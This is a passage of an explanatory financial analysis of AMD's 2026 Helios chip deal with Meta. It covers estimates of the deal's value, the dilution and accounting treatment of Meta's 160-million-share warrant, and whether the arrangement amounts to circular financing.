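Morningstar thought the investment was better than the two warrants for a similar reason, but noted that AMD was again giving something to a customer. Anthropic may also have preferred cash, which it can spend on data centres well before a warrant would give it any shares. Anthropic's order is a third the size of Meta's, and AMD's share price had more than doubled in 2026 before the announcement, so AMD had less need to offer such generous terms.

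Large cloud companies appear to have bought Helios without either kind of incentive. Oracle ordered an initial 50,000 MI450 GPUs in October 2025, and AMD reported the order without mentioning a warrant or an investment. At 72 GPUs and 245 kilowatts per rack, that is about 170 megawatts, much less than Meta's first gigawatt. On 20 July 2026, AMD announced that Microsoft would deploy Helios in Azure to run advanced AI models for itself and its customers. Microsoft is one of the largest potential buyers, so its order is better evidence than Oracle's that the warrants did not become standard.

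| Customer | Announced | Size | Warrant | AMD investment in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | 160 million shares | None known |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs at first | None known | None known |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | 160 million shares | $1 billion, announced in October 2026 |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Not known | None known | None known |
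| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | None announced | Up to $5 billion |

In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) also named Cirrascale, HUMAIN, Tensorwave and Vultr among the companies deploying Helios. These are smaller cloud and AI companies, so their orders are weak evidence of what a customer with Meta's bargaining power can demand.

Colliander (2026) reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD's charge for customer warrants in the third quarter of 2026 related only to OpenAI and Meta. However, AMD began recording that cost as deliveries started, so the charge might not yet include a warrant for a customer whose chips arrive in 2027.

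No third customer is known to have received a warrant, so Arcuri's fear has not come true in its simplest form. But AMD's two largest orders both came with warrants, and the company has not shown that it can win a 6-gigawatt order without one. AMD also agreed in October 2026 to invest $1 billion in Meta, and it is not known to have made a similar commitment to OpenAI.

Even the Microsoft order may be partly tied to the warrants. Morningstar suspected that the order overlaps with the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, because both companies run models on Azure. OpenAI's warrant counts purchases through authorised third parties. If Microsoft is one of them and buys Helios racks for OpenAI's use, AMD could owe OpenAI shares for chips that Microsoft bought.

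## How much is the deal worth?

Neither Meta nor AMD has published a total value for the deal. News outlets' estimates on the day of the announcement ranged from $60 billion to more than $100 billion. AMD had given them only a loose figure, "double-digit billions" of dollars in revenue per gigawatt.

### Where the figures came from

Lisa Su told reporters that "each gigawatt of compute is worth double-digit billions", according to The Irish Times' *Meta agrees multibillion-dollar chip deal with AMD* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that she declined to be more specific. On the call with analysts, Jean Hu spoke of "significant double digit billions", which suggests more than the minimum of $10 billion. DataCentreNews UK reported that the companies did not disclose the number of GPUs either, so nobody could calculate the total from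 a price per chip.

Taken literally, "double-digit billions" per gigawatt means $10 billion to $99 billion, so six gigawatts could bring AMD between $60 billion and $594 billion.

The bottom of that range matches the lower headline figure. Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) gave the value as "up to $60 billion" over five years and attributed the number to AMD, without showing a calculation. AMD did not mention it on the analysts' call. Someone at AMD may have given it to Reuters separately, or the reporters may have multiplied six gigawatts by $10 billion, the lowest price per gigawatt that AMD's phrase allows. If they did multiply, "up to" makes sense for the quantity, because Meta may buy fewer than six gigawatts, but not for the price, which could be more than $10 billion per gigawatt.

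The higher figure came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the deal was worth more than $100 billion and that each gigawatt would bring AMD tens of billions in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Meta strike $100 billion AI deal*. A total of $100 billion is about $16.7 billion per gigawatt. "Tens of billions" strictly means at least $20 billion per gigawatt, or $120 billion in all, so the Journal was probably using the phrase loosely.

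Other outlets then repeated one or both numbers. Gulf Industry credited the Journal. Chapman wrote that the agreement "could potentially" be worth more than $100 billion, without giving a basis. EMARKETER's *Meta locks in AMD power with $100 billion deal* gives the value as "over $60 billion" in its opening sentence.

Analysts at Wolfe Research expected the deal to be worth $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, according to Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta*. The Next Platform's *Some More Game Theory, This Time On The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* (2026) assumed that a gigawatt could power 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs, or 3.3 million over six gigawatts at the midpoint. It assumed an average price of $35,000 per GPU.

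| Source of the estimate | Six gigawatts | Per gigawatt | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Up to $60 billion | $10 billion | Attributed to AMD, no calculation |
| Wall Street Journal, via Tom's Hardware | More than $100 billion | More than $16.7 billion | Tens of billions in revenue per gigawatt |
| Wolfe Research, via Neowin | $90–120 billion | $15–20 billion | Analysts' estimate of the value per gigawatt |
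| The Next Platform, GPUs only | $115.5 billion | $19.3 billion | 3.3 million GPUs at $35,000 |
| The Next Platform, all computing hardware | About $210 billion | About $35 billion | GPUs plus racks, networking and storage |

The Next Platform's total depends heavily on its GPU count. The midpoint of that count allows only about 1,800 watts per GPU, including a share of the power for everything else, but AMD later gave a maximum of 2,500 watts for the standard GPU alone. If a gigawatt covers complete standard racks, it supports about 294,000 GPUs, which would cost $10.3 billion at $35,000 each. Six gigawatts would then cost about $62 billion, almost exactly the Reuters figure. Meta's custom GPU probably uses less power than the standard one, so more would fit in each gigawatt, but each should also cost less.

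Discussing the warrant on the February call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America assumed that AMD would earn $30 billion to $35 billion in net income from the deal. That would be 50% to 58% of revenue if the deal brought in $60 billion, a far higher share than AMD earns on its business as a whole. With $100 billion in revenue, the share would be 30% to 35%, so Arya was probably assuming a total closer to $100 billion.

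*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, described the warrants as close to a 105% rebate once AMD's shares reach $600. At that price, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If that is 105% of what Meta spends, its purchases would total about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. However, the article gave the same percentage for OpenAI and Meta, so it may not reflect the price of Meta's custom chip.

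### What a price per gigawatt includes

When asked about revenue per gigawatt, Su said "let's call it the GPUs". Hu called the same money "data center AI revenue", and Bloomberg wrote that Meta would buy both chips and computers. These descriptions could refer to quite different amounts.

A Helios rack contains many parts besides GPUs, and AMD does not make all of them. AMD has no network switch of its own for connecting the GPUs, so Broadcom supplies the switches. If AMD sells Meta complete racks, its revenue includes the price of those switches, but much of that money goes to Broadcom. If Meta buys the switches itself, AMD reports less revenue but may earn nearly the same profit.

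The network between racks costs extra. Shan and colleagues expected it to cost about $8,000 per GPU in a cluster of 131,000 standard GPUs. That is $576,000 for a rack of 72, or more than a tenth of the rack's reported price. AMD makes the network cards, but other companies supply switches and optical parts, so only some of this would be AMD revenue.

The per-gigawatt figure probably also excludes separate EPYC servers. If Meta bought a million EPYC CPUs at a hypothetical average price of $5,000, AMD would receive another $5 billion.

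The Next Platform's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt leaves out buildings, cooling plants and electricity, which AMD does not sell. A data centre's full cost would be higher, so comparing it with AMD's revenue makes the deal look suspiciously cheap.

Multiplying the price of the first gigawatt by six also assumes later chips will cost about the same per watt. Epoch AI's finding that watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat supports this, but Helios prices have been less steady. TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* put the rack at $3 million when AMD showed it in October 2025. By July 2026, Mujtaba put it at $5 million to $5.5 million. The two figures may be different kinds of estimate, but expensive memory could explain part of the increase. Shan and colleagues believed tight supply had already led AMD to drop a second, slower type of memory from the design.

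### An estimate from rack prices

A rough estimate of a gigawatt's value is the number of standard Helios racks it can power multiplied by the July price per rack. The number of racks depends on what counts towards the gigawatt.

| What the gigawatt covers | Racks | Value per gigawatt | Six gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 5,560 | $27.8–30.6 billion | $167–183 billion |
| Complete racks | 4,080 | $20.4–22.4 billion | $122–135 billion |
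| Racks plus 40% for the building | 2,920 | $14.6–16.1 billion | $88–96 billion |
| Racks, outside equipment and the building | 2,560 | $12.8–14.1 billion | $77–84 billion |

The table therefore gives $13 billion to $22 billion per gigawatt if the companies count more than the GPUs' power. This range includes Wolfe Research's estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion, which Wolfe made five months before the rack prices appeared. The companies may count only the GPUs' power, but that would give a much higher value than Wolfe's estimate.

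Some combinations of rack price and racks per gigawatt don't fit AMD's statement that each gigawatt will bring in double-digit billions of dollars. At TechRadar's earlier price of $3 million per rack, 2,920 racks would bring in only $8.8 billion. That price fits only if a gigawatt covers more racks, since 4,080 racks would bring in $12.2 billion.

The table uses ServeTheHome's figure of 245 kilowatts per rack, which is more believable than lower ratings because the GPUs alone can draw 180 kilowatts. Introl's *AMD Helios Challenges NVIDIA* gives about 140 kilowatts, which would raise the estimate, allowing more than 7,000 racks per gigawatt and a value above $35 billion.

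The price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack is uncertain. Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* attributed it to an unnamed "industry estimate" and warned that large customers rarely pay a simple list price. Support, software, networking and cooling can change the final bill. Meta is ordering thousands of racks, so it should get a discount, perhaps a large one.

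The weakest assumption, though, is that Meta is buying standard racks. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's orders are for the custom GPU, which has half as many compute dies as the standard one and less memory. Meta's rack also has six network switches, each with half the standard capacity, instead of the usual twelve, and its power supplies are in a separate cabinet.

A rack with smaller GPUs should cost less, but Meta would need more racks to reach a gigawatt. If each GPU used half the power, Meta would need about 4,600 racks instead of 2,920. Both counts add 40% to the racks' power use to cover the rest of the building. For AMD's revenue per gigawatt to stay the same, each of Meta's racks would have to cost about 63% of the standard price, or $3.2 million to $3.5 million.

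If Meta instead paid half the standard price, the gigawatt would be worth $11.5 billion to $12.7 billion. Counting only the power of complete racks, at 155 kilowatts each, would bring it to between $16 billion and $18 billion. The half price is hypothetical, but the calculation suggests that the custom chip affects the value of a gigawatt less than one might expect from its size, because a gigawatt holds more of the cheaper racks, which partly offsets their lower price.

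A reasonable range that covers both kinds of rack is $12 billion to $22 billion per gigawatt, or about $70 billion to $135 billion for six. The range is less reliable for the later gigawatts. Shan and colleagues expected AMD's next generation, the MI500, to link 256 GPUs across three racks, so its price per rack would not be directly comparable with that of earlier racks.

### Comparison with Nvidia's prices

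The Next Platform also guessed that Meta's February order from Nvidia would include 2 million to 3 million GPUs and cost $110 billion to $167 billion. This assumes systems equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the generation before Rubin. That is about $55,000 per GPU, or $4 million per rack.

This converts to a rough price per gigawatt. If each GPU draws 1,400 watts, multiplying by 2.44, Epoch AI's factor for the rest of the facility, gives about 3,400 watts per GPU. A one-gigawatt data centre could then hold about 293,000 of these GPUs, worth roughly $16 billion. The most comparable figure for standard Helios racks is $13 billion to $14 billion, which also allows for the building and outside equipment. On these estimates, a Helios rack costs more than a GB300 rack but also draws more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt.

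Digital Citizen gave an expected price of $3.5 million to $4 million for the newer Rubin rack, which would make Helios about 40% more expensive. A gigawatt of Rubin systems would cost nearly 30% less than a gigawatt of Helios if both racks drew 245 kilowatts, but about the same if the Rubin rack drew only 175 kilowatts. Digital Citizen cautioned that the two prices may not cover the same components and services. The estimates are too rough to show which supplier charges Meta more for a gigawatt, and they don't account for how much computing the chips do.

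### Which figure answers which question?

Meta is committed to buying only the first gigawatt, so the headline totals overstate what it has promised to spend. AMD says that gigawatt is worth at least $10 billion, and the figure is probably between $12 billion and $22 billion. The Next Platform expected Meta to sign for the other five gigawatts in batches, at an average of 1.25 gigawatts a year from 2027 through 2030.

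The totals of $60 billion and $100 billion describe the contract at its maximum size. At that size, "more than $100 billion" is plausible and $60 billion is a floor. The difference is large even for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has committed the company to spending $600 billion on data centres by the end of the decade, according to The Next Platform. AMD's share of that would be 10% at $60 billion and 19% at $115.5 billion. Both shares will probably be smaller, because Meta expects to spend nearly a quarter of the $600 billion in 2026 alone and is likely to exceed that total.

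AMD's expected revenue is lower than the maximum because Meta may not buy all six gigawatts. If an investor expected Meta to buy the first gigawatt and half of the other five, at $15 billion per gigawatt, the expected revenue would be 3.5 × $15 billion, or $52.5 billion. That is less than the Reuters total, even though it assumes a 50% higher price per gigawatt.

Shan and colleagues gave a reason to think Meta might stop early. They reported that Meta's recommendation teams chose the smaller GPU before the company formed TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models, and that TBD Lab has no interest in the resulting system. They expected this to badly hurt AMD's sales to Meta unless AMD could persuade TBD Lab to take the standard chip. They also thought the standard chip would be competitive with Nvidia's, and that Zuckerberg had begun to reconsider Meta's infrastructure strategy.

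The deal's added revenue for AMD is smaller still because, as Neowin pointed out, Meta was already a customer and not all the money is new. If Meta would have bought one gigawatt of chips anyway, the deal adds five, and AMD gave Meta the warrant in exchange for those five.

The value of the warrant shares is a separate amount, which goes from AMD's shareholders to Meta, in the opposite direction to the payment for the chips. The two are easy to confuse because the shares would be worth up to $96 billion at $600 a share, close to the $100 billion given for the chips. A reader commenting below the Tom's Hardware article explained the $100 billion as the value of the shares. Adding the two amounts would make no sense, because the shares reduce the net cost of the chips for Meta and are part of the price AMD's existing shareholders pay for winning the order.

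## What does the warrant cost AMD's shareholders?

If Meta earns the whole warrant, AMD's existing shareholders will give up 8.9% of their company for almost no cash. In return, AMD profits from selling up to 6 gigawatts of chips, and the order may help it sell more to other customers. It is hard to tell whether that is a good exchange, because the cost of the shares rises with AMD's share price and most of the benefit is still to come.

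### Dilution

AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* for the 2025 financial year. AMD would issue 160 million new shares to Meta, raising the total to 1.790 billion. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company, an effect investors call dilution.

Issuing all 160 million shares would increase AMD's share count by 9.8%, and the new shares would make up 8.9% of the larger total. OpenAI's warrant covers the same number of shares, so the two warrants together could increase AMD's share count by almost a fifth.

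| | AMD shares | New shares as % of old total | New shares as % of new total | Stake of an investor who started with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.630 billion | – | – | 1% |
| After Meta's full warrant | 1.790 billion | 9.8% | 8.9% | 0.91% |
| After both full warrants | 1.950 billion | 19.6% | 16.4% | 0.84% |

Dilution matters to investors mainly because AMD has to divide its profit among more shares. The company aims to earn more than $20 a share annually within three to five years. With 1.630 billion shares, earning $20 a share takes a profit of $32.6 billion. If Meta's warrant raised the count to 1.790 billion, the same profit would come to $18.21 a share, and AMD would need another $3.2 billion a year to reach $20. Offsetting OpenAI's warrant would take a further $3.2 billion a year, though AMD set the target a month after signing with OpenAI and probably allowed for that.

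AMD also gives shares to its employees, but far fewer. Its total number of shares rose by 2.1 million between the end of January and 29 July, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter.

In principle, AMD could cancel the dilution by buying back 160 million shares. At the 2 November closing price of $466.84, reported in EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026), this would cost $74.7 billion. AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and had spent $221 million on buybacks in the previous six months. Reversing dilution of this size would take AMD many years.

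AMD apparently did not need its shareholders' approval for the warrant. It already had authority to issue up to 4 billion shares. Nasdaq, where AMD is listed, generally requires a vote when a company privately issues shares at a below-market price and they equal 20% or more of its existing total. Meta's warrant covers about half that many shares, and the two warrants together fall just short of the threshold.

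### A price cut paid in shares

The warrant has almost the same effect as if AMD sold 160 million new shares on the stock market and gave Meta all the money as a refund on its chips. Either way, existing shareholders' percentage of the company would fall by the same amount, and Meta would get cheaper chips. The main differences are that Meta has to meet the warrant's vesting and exercise conditions, and that the size of the refund depends on AMD's share price.

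In a tax clause, Meta and AMD agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" for tax purposes. They also agreed that the warrant is not payment for services and that Meta receives no taxable compensation when AMD issues it or when Meta exercises it. Neither company may tell the tax authorities anything different unless the law requires it.

A buyer normally pays no tax on a rebate when it arrives. The rebate lowers the cost of the goods, so Meta would have less to deduct from its taxable profits as the chips lose value. AMD could subtract the rebate from its taxable sales. If the tax authorities accepted a rebate of $74.7 billion and AMD saved tax on all of it at 13%, the rate it uses in its adjusted results for 2026, its shareholders would recover $9.7 billion of the cost. The saving could be smaller or come much later, since AMD would need enough taxable profit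 to use the deduction.

The next table compares the value of all 160 million shares with the two best-known estimates of Meta's total bill for 6 gigawatts.

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Compared with $60 billion of chips | Compared with $100 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $187.50 | $30.0 billion | 50% | 30% |
| $300 | $48.0 billion | 80% | 48% |
| $466.84 | $74.7 billion | 124% | 75% |
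| $600 | $96.0 billion | 160% | 96% |

The shares would be worth as much as the chips at a share price of $375 if the chips cost $60 billion, or $625 if they cost $100 billion. Shan and colleagues used this kind of comparison to calculate a 105% rebate at $600 a share.

AMD would still receive the full $60 billion in cash, so these percentages, including the 160% figure, should not be read as Meta's discount. The table assumes that every tranche vests, which cannot happen until AMD's share price has reached $600. The lower prices in the table can therefore apply to all 160 million shares only if the price reaches $600 and then falls.

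The price thresholds also mean that other shareholders gain before Meta receives its last shares. If AMD's share price rose from $187.50 to $600, the 1.630 billion existing shares would gain $673 billion, seven times what Meta's shares would be worth.

Some of Meta's gain might not be a discount. If a tranche vested at $350 and Meta held the shares until they reached $600, the last $250 per share would be an investment gain that anyone who bought AMD shares at $350 would also have made. AMD may also have charged more for the chips because it was giving Meta the warrant. If Meta paid $18 billion for a gigawatt of chips that would otherwise have cost $15 billion, the first $3 billion of shares would only offset the higher price.

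AMD's shareholders gain from the deal only if it adds more to AMD's value than the shares Meta receives are worth. With all of Meta's shares issued and a price of $600, AMD would be worth $1,074 billion, of which the existing shareholders would own $978 billion. They would have gained only if AMD would have been worth less than $978 billion without the deal, which means the deal would have to add more than $96 billion. Nobody can observe what AMD would have been worth without Meta's order, so any estimate of the deal's benefit involves some guesswork.

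### Arya's question

Vivek Arya of Bank of America told AMD's executives on the conference call of 24 February that the company was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock in return for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income. "It seems like an even swap", he said, according to AMD's transcript, and he asked where the economic gain was.

Lisa Su replied that the deal was "very accretive" to AMD's earnings, and therefore very good for its shareholders. A deal is accretive if it raises earnings per share even after the company counts the new shares. Su also asked investors to look beyond the direct profit to the effect on AMD's future products, the scale of its business and the maturity of its software. She did not dispute Arya's figures or offer any of her own.

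Jean Hu did not answer Arya, but she had already made a similar claim in her prepared remarks, saying the deal would add to non-GAAP earnings per share. GAAP is the accounting rules that US companies have to follow, and non-GAAP results are a company's own version, which leaves out certain items. Hu said on the same call that the custom chip adds little to AMD's operating expenses. AMD could therefore keep most of the gross profit on Meta's chips.

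Arya's $30 billion works out to $187.50 a share, which was probably too high an estimate of the warrant's cost on that day. A conditional right to receive a share cannot be worth more than the share itself, so the warrant was worth at most the market price of 160 million shares. Its true value was lower, because Meta could earn all the shares only if it bought 6 gigawatts of chips and AMD's share price more than tripled.

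Arya's profit figure was also favorable to AMD. The profit depends on Meta buying all 6 gigawatts and would arrive over about five years. If AMD earned $32.5 billion in five equal yearly amounts, an investor who wanted a 10% annual return would value them at $24.6 billion today.

AMD might also have earned some of that profit without the warrant. If Meta would have bought one of the 6 gigawatts anyway, the warrant would bring in only five-sixths of the profit, or $27 billion before adjusting for the delay. Arya's "even swap" was therefore too simple, but he was right that the cost and the direct profit were similar, and Su's answer did not refute this.

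Her claim that the deal is accretive is plausible but weaker than it sounds. Suppose AMD would have earned $32.6 billion a year without Meta, or $20 a share. If Meta's order added $6.5 billion a year, AMD would earn $21.84 a share even after issuing all 160 million shares. Earnings per share would rise by 9%, and by more in the early years, before Meta had received most of its shares.

The new shares remain outstanding after the order ends, however. If Meta stopped buying in 2031 and the deal had not helped the rest of AMD's business, earnings would fall to $18.21 a share, compared with $20 if AMD had never signed. Earnings per share would also be 9% lower than without the deal in every later year. The deal can therefore raise earnings per share for five years and still leave AMD's shareholders worse off. To avoid that, AMD has to keep Meta as a customer or earn at least $3.2 billion a year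 more from other customers because of the deal.

Srini Pajjuri of RBC Capital Markets asked whether AMD's target of $20 a share already included Meta. Su said AMD had not specifically included the deal when it set the target in November 2025. She thought the deal made it clearer how AMD would reach and exceed $20, but she did not raise the target. That suggests AMD was somewhat cautious about the five optional gigawatts, or had already assumed it would win large orders from someone.

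### How the warrant appears in AMD's accounts

Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally deducts their value from its revenue, as it would with a cash rebate. It estimates that value on the day it grants the shares, allowing for any conditions attached to them, and makes the deduction gradually as it delivers the goods. If the company classes the warrant as a liability, it must also re-estimate the value every quarter. It records any change caused by the share price in its income statement, but outside revenue.

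AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter and its report for the second have no separate line for customer warrants in the main financial statements. The statements of shareholders' equity account for every change in the money investors have paid into the company, and none comes from a warrant. This fits the delivery schedule, since AMD had not yet begun shipping the chips that count towards the first tranches.

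The $1.1 billion charge that AMD took in the third quarter was a loss of $1.097 billion on its "customer warrant liabilities", as Blackwood (2026) reported in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Blackwood does not divide the amount between OpenAI's warrant and Meta's. AMD recorded this paper loss because the shares it expects to hand over had become more valuable, and it did not pay the amount to anyone.

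The table combines Blackwood's figures with those AMD (2026) published for the first two quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except earnings per share.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP operating income | 1.476 | 1.990 | 2.832 |
| Non-GAAP operating income | 2.540 | 3.094 | 3.923 |
| Difference in operating income | 1.064 | 1.104 | 1.091 |
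| Loss on customer warrants | None listed | None listed | 1.097 |
| GAAP net income | 1.383 | 2.297 | 2.428 |
| Non-GAAP net income | 2.265 | 2.760 | 3.471 |
| GAAP earnings per share | $0.84 | $1.38 | $1.46 |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.37 | $1.66 | $2.09 |

The difference between AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP operating income hardly changed in the third quarter. It would have roughly doubled if AMD had counted the warrant loss as an operating cost, so AMD must have recorded the loss below operating income on its income statement. This helps explain why GAAP operating income rose 42% from the second quarter while GAAP net income rose only 6%.

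The $1.043 billion gap between GAAP and non-GAAP net income does not measure the effect of the warrants. AMD also excludes employees' share awards and some costs of past acquisitions from its non-GAAP results, and those items alone usually come to about $1 billion a quarter. Other adjustments must have reduced the gap. In the second quarter, for example, AMD removed $483 million of investment gains from its non-GAAP profit, and it may have removed larger gains in the third.

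AMD's non-GAAP earnings leave out items that the company does not consider "indicative of its core operating performance". There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the warrant loss, because it depends on AMD's share price, which can move for reasons unrelated to how many chips the company sold that quarter. If investors became more pessimistic about AMD and its share price fell, the liability would shrink and AMD would record a gain, which would raise its GAAP profit. The loss also uses no cash. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the results call, noted that it affects neither non-GAAP earnings nor free cash flow.

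The argument against excluding the losses from AMD's non-GAAP results is that AMD issued the warrants to win these orders. The non-GAAP results include all the revenue from the chips but leave out much of what the orders may cost shareholders. The losses are also likely to recur for as long as AMD delivers chips under the two agreements and its share price keeps rising.

Non-GAAP results probably include part of the warrant's cost. AMD reports the same revenue in its GAAP and non-GAAP results, so deducting the warrant's original value from revenue lowers both. Suppose one warrant share was worth $150 (an invented figure) when AMD granted the warrant and $467 when it delivered the chips. AMD would deduct $150 from revenue and record the other $317 as a fair-value loss, which non-GAAP profit excludes. GAAP profit before tax would fall by $467 and non-GAAP profit by $150, about a third as much.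 AMD's main financial statements do not show how much it has deducted so far.

AMD forecast double-digit billions in revenue per gigawatt, but Su and Hu did not tell the analysts whether that was the amount Meta would pay or the smaller amount left after the deduction.

AMD has not yet recorded most of the possible cost in its accounts. At $466.84 each, the 320 million shares in the two warrants would be worth $149 billion, more than 130 times the third-quarter loss. Later losses could be much larger, because for every 10 million shares that AMD counts in the liability, a rise of $50 per share in their value adds $500 million to the loss.

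AMD's share count includes very few of the warrant shares. Dividing third-quarter profit by earnings per share gives about 1.66 billion shares, almost the same as in the second quarter. If AMD had included all 160 million of Meta's shares, its non-GAAP earnings would have been $1.91 a share instead of the reported $2.09. Including OpenAI's shares as well would have reduced them to $1.75. Those figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, because they include all the new shares but only the first profits from the two deals.

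Non-GAAP earnings per share therefore can't be used to answer Arya's question. Meta's shares will lower the figure once they enter the share count, but the percentage drop depends only on the number of shares, not on their value. Issuing 160 million shares lowers earnings per share by the same percentage whether AMD could have sold them for $30 billion or for $96 billion. A shareholder needs to know the shares' value to decide whether AMD overpaid for Meta's order.

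### Is the profit enough?

AMD's recent margins give a rough range for its direct profit from Meta. Its data centre business had an operating margin of about 34% in the third quarter, according to Blackwood. The margin on Meta's order may be higher, because Hu expected little extra operating expense. It could be as high as AMD's non-GAAP gross margin of 56%, which deducts only the cost of making its products. That is probably too optimistic, since the figure covers the whole company and Helios contains a lot of expensive memory.

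The last column below gives the share price at which Meta's 160 million shares would be worth the same as AMD's profit after 13% tax.

| Margin | Revenue from Meta | Profit after tax | Break-even share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | $60 billion | $17.7 billion | $111 |
| 34% | $100 billion | $29.6 billion | $185 |
| 56% | $60 billion | $29.2 billion | $183 |
| 56% | $100 billion | $48.7 billion | $305 |

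Arya's profit estimate falls within this range. At the share price he used, $187.50, the deal roughly breaks even in two of the four cases, loses money for shareholders in one and makes money in the other. At November's price of $466.84, the full warrant would cost more than the direct profit in all four cases, by $26 billion to $57 billion before any tax saving from the rebate.

AMD's existing shareholders still gained overall if the Meta agreement raised the value of the rest of AMD's business by more than the shortfall. The shortfall was between 3% and 8% of the company's value, which was about $762 billion at the November price.

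There are good reasons to think the agreement raised AMD's value at least somewhat. Meta's order could bring in $12 billion to $20 billion a year, a large sum compared with the $12.5 billion in revenue from AMD's whole data centre business in the first half of 2026. AMD spent $4.9 billion on research and development in the same six months, and much of that spending stays the same however many chips it sells. A large, dependable order spreads those costs over more chips and strengthens AMD's position in negotiating for manufacturing capacity and memory. Meta's engineers also improve ROCm for everyone who uses it. Microsoft and Anthropic chose Helios a few months later, and neither is known to have received a warrant.

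It is much harder to say how much of this AMD owes to Meta. OpenAI had already placed an order of the same size, so AMD did not need Meta's order to show that a leading AI company would buy its chips. Demand for AI computing was also growing quickly enough to help every supplier. The benefits that Su described are real, but a second 6-gigawatt customer probably added less to AMD's reputation than the first, even though AMD granted both customers warrants for the same number of shares.

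AMD could have offered Meta a cash discount instead. A 30% discount on $100 billion of chips would have cost $30 billion, even if AMD's share price collapsed. The warrant costs less when AMD does badly, and it leaves the company with more cash to pay its suppliers. But its cost in dollars has no upper limit. AMD promised Meta a fixed number of shares just before those shares became much more valuable, and with hindsight a 30% discount would have been cheaper than the full warrant.

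If Meta buys only the binding first gigawatt, whether AMD's shareholders profit depends on the size of the warrant's first tranche, which is secret. At $15 billion of revenue and the same two margins, that gigawatt would earn AMD $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion after tax, the value of 9.5 million to 15.7 million shares at the November price. If the first tranche is a sixth of the warrant, or 26.7 million shares, Meta could receive $12.4 billion of stock for a gigawatt that earned AMD at most $7.3 billion. With a first tranche of 9 million shares, AMD's shareholders would profit even if Meta never ordered again.

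## Is the deal circular financing?

The deal is circular financing by the broadest definition, in which a supplier gives money or equity to a customer that buys its products. AMD promised Meta equity from the start. The usual objection to such deals is that the supplier ends up paying for its own sales, but Meta can pay for AMD's chips without AMD's help. In October 2026 AMD also pledged to invest $1 billion in Meta, which makes the deal look more circular, though the sum is tiny compared with what Meta spends.

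### What critics object to

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the company's chips. The chip company reports $10 billion of revenue, although the money was its own. At AMD's gross margin of 56%, the company has in effect exchanged chips that cost $4.4 billion to make for shares in its customer. If the customer fails, the shares become worthless and the orders stop.

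Investors who looked only at the revenue would have greatly overestimated demand. They might have lent the chip company money to expand, and its suppliers might have built factories to keep up, so both would lose money too. Something similar happened to telecoms equipment makers around 2001. Lucent and some of its rivals had lent young telephone companies money to buy their equipment, and many of those customers went bankrupt.

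In AI, most of this criticism has been about Nvidia. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. Smith noted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025) that almost every article expressing concern about an AI bust mentions such deals.

The economist Dean Baker made a stronger claim in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), arguing that Nvidia was to a large extent funding the purchases of its own chips through shareholdings, loans and loan guarantees. He wrote after the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and expected demand for the chips to fall sharply if the next chief executive was less willing to finance customers. That prediction is a useful test because demand that didn't depend on Nvidia's financing would survive such a change.

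Others have worried about how far the losses could spread. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets* reported that some analysts call Nvidia the central bank of the AI boom. Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026) considered what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's financing collapsed.

On the day of the announcement, Built In's *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (2026) placed the Meta deal in a series of "major circular financing arrangements", citing the warrant for about 10% of AMD. The warrant shows that AMD is giving something to its customer, but it is much weaker evidence that Meta needs AMD's help to buy the chips. That kind of dependence on the supplier is the main concern about Nvidia's deals.

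ABI Research pointed out that the stake also goes the opposite way from Nvidia's, because the warrant makes the customer a shareholder in its supplier. This difference determines who pays cash and when. But it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the AMD shares under the warrant could be worth as much as the chips.

### AMD pays after Meta does

Under the February agreement, Meta orders chips from AMD and pays for them in cash. AMD does not lend Meta money or invest in it. Meta can receive AMD shares only after the purchase, share-price and other conditions are met.

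| Stage | Meta provides | AMD provides |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | A commitment to buy the first gigawatt | A warrant, with no shares earned yet |
| From the second half of 2026 | Cash for chips | Chips |
| After Meta meets the warrant's conditions | One cent a share | Up to 160 million new AMD shares |
| Pledge of October 2026 | Meta shares at the public offering price | $1 billion in cash |

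For the first gigawatt, Meta could meet the purchase condition shortly before it pays the last bills. That tranche vests on shipment, and large companies often pay suppliers some weeks after receiving the goods. AMD has not published the payment terms, but a delay of a few weeks would be ordinary trade credit.

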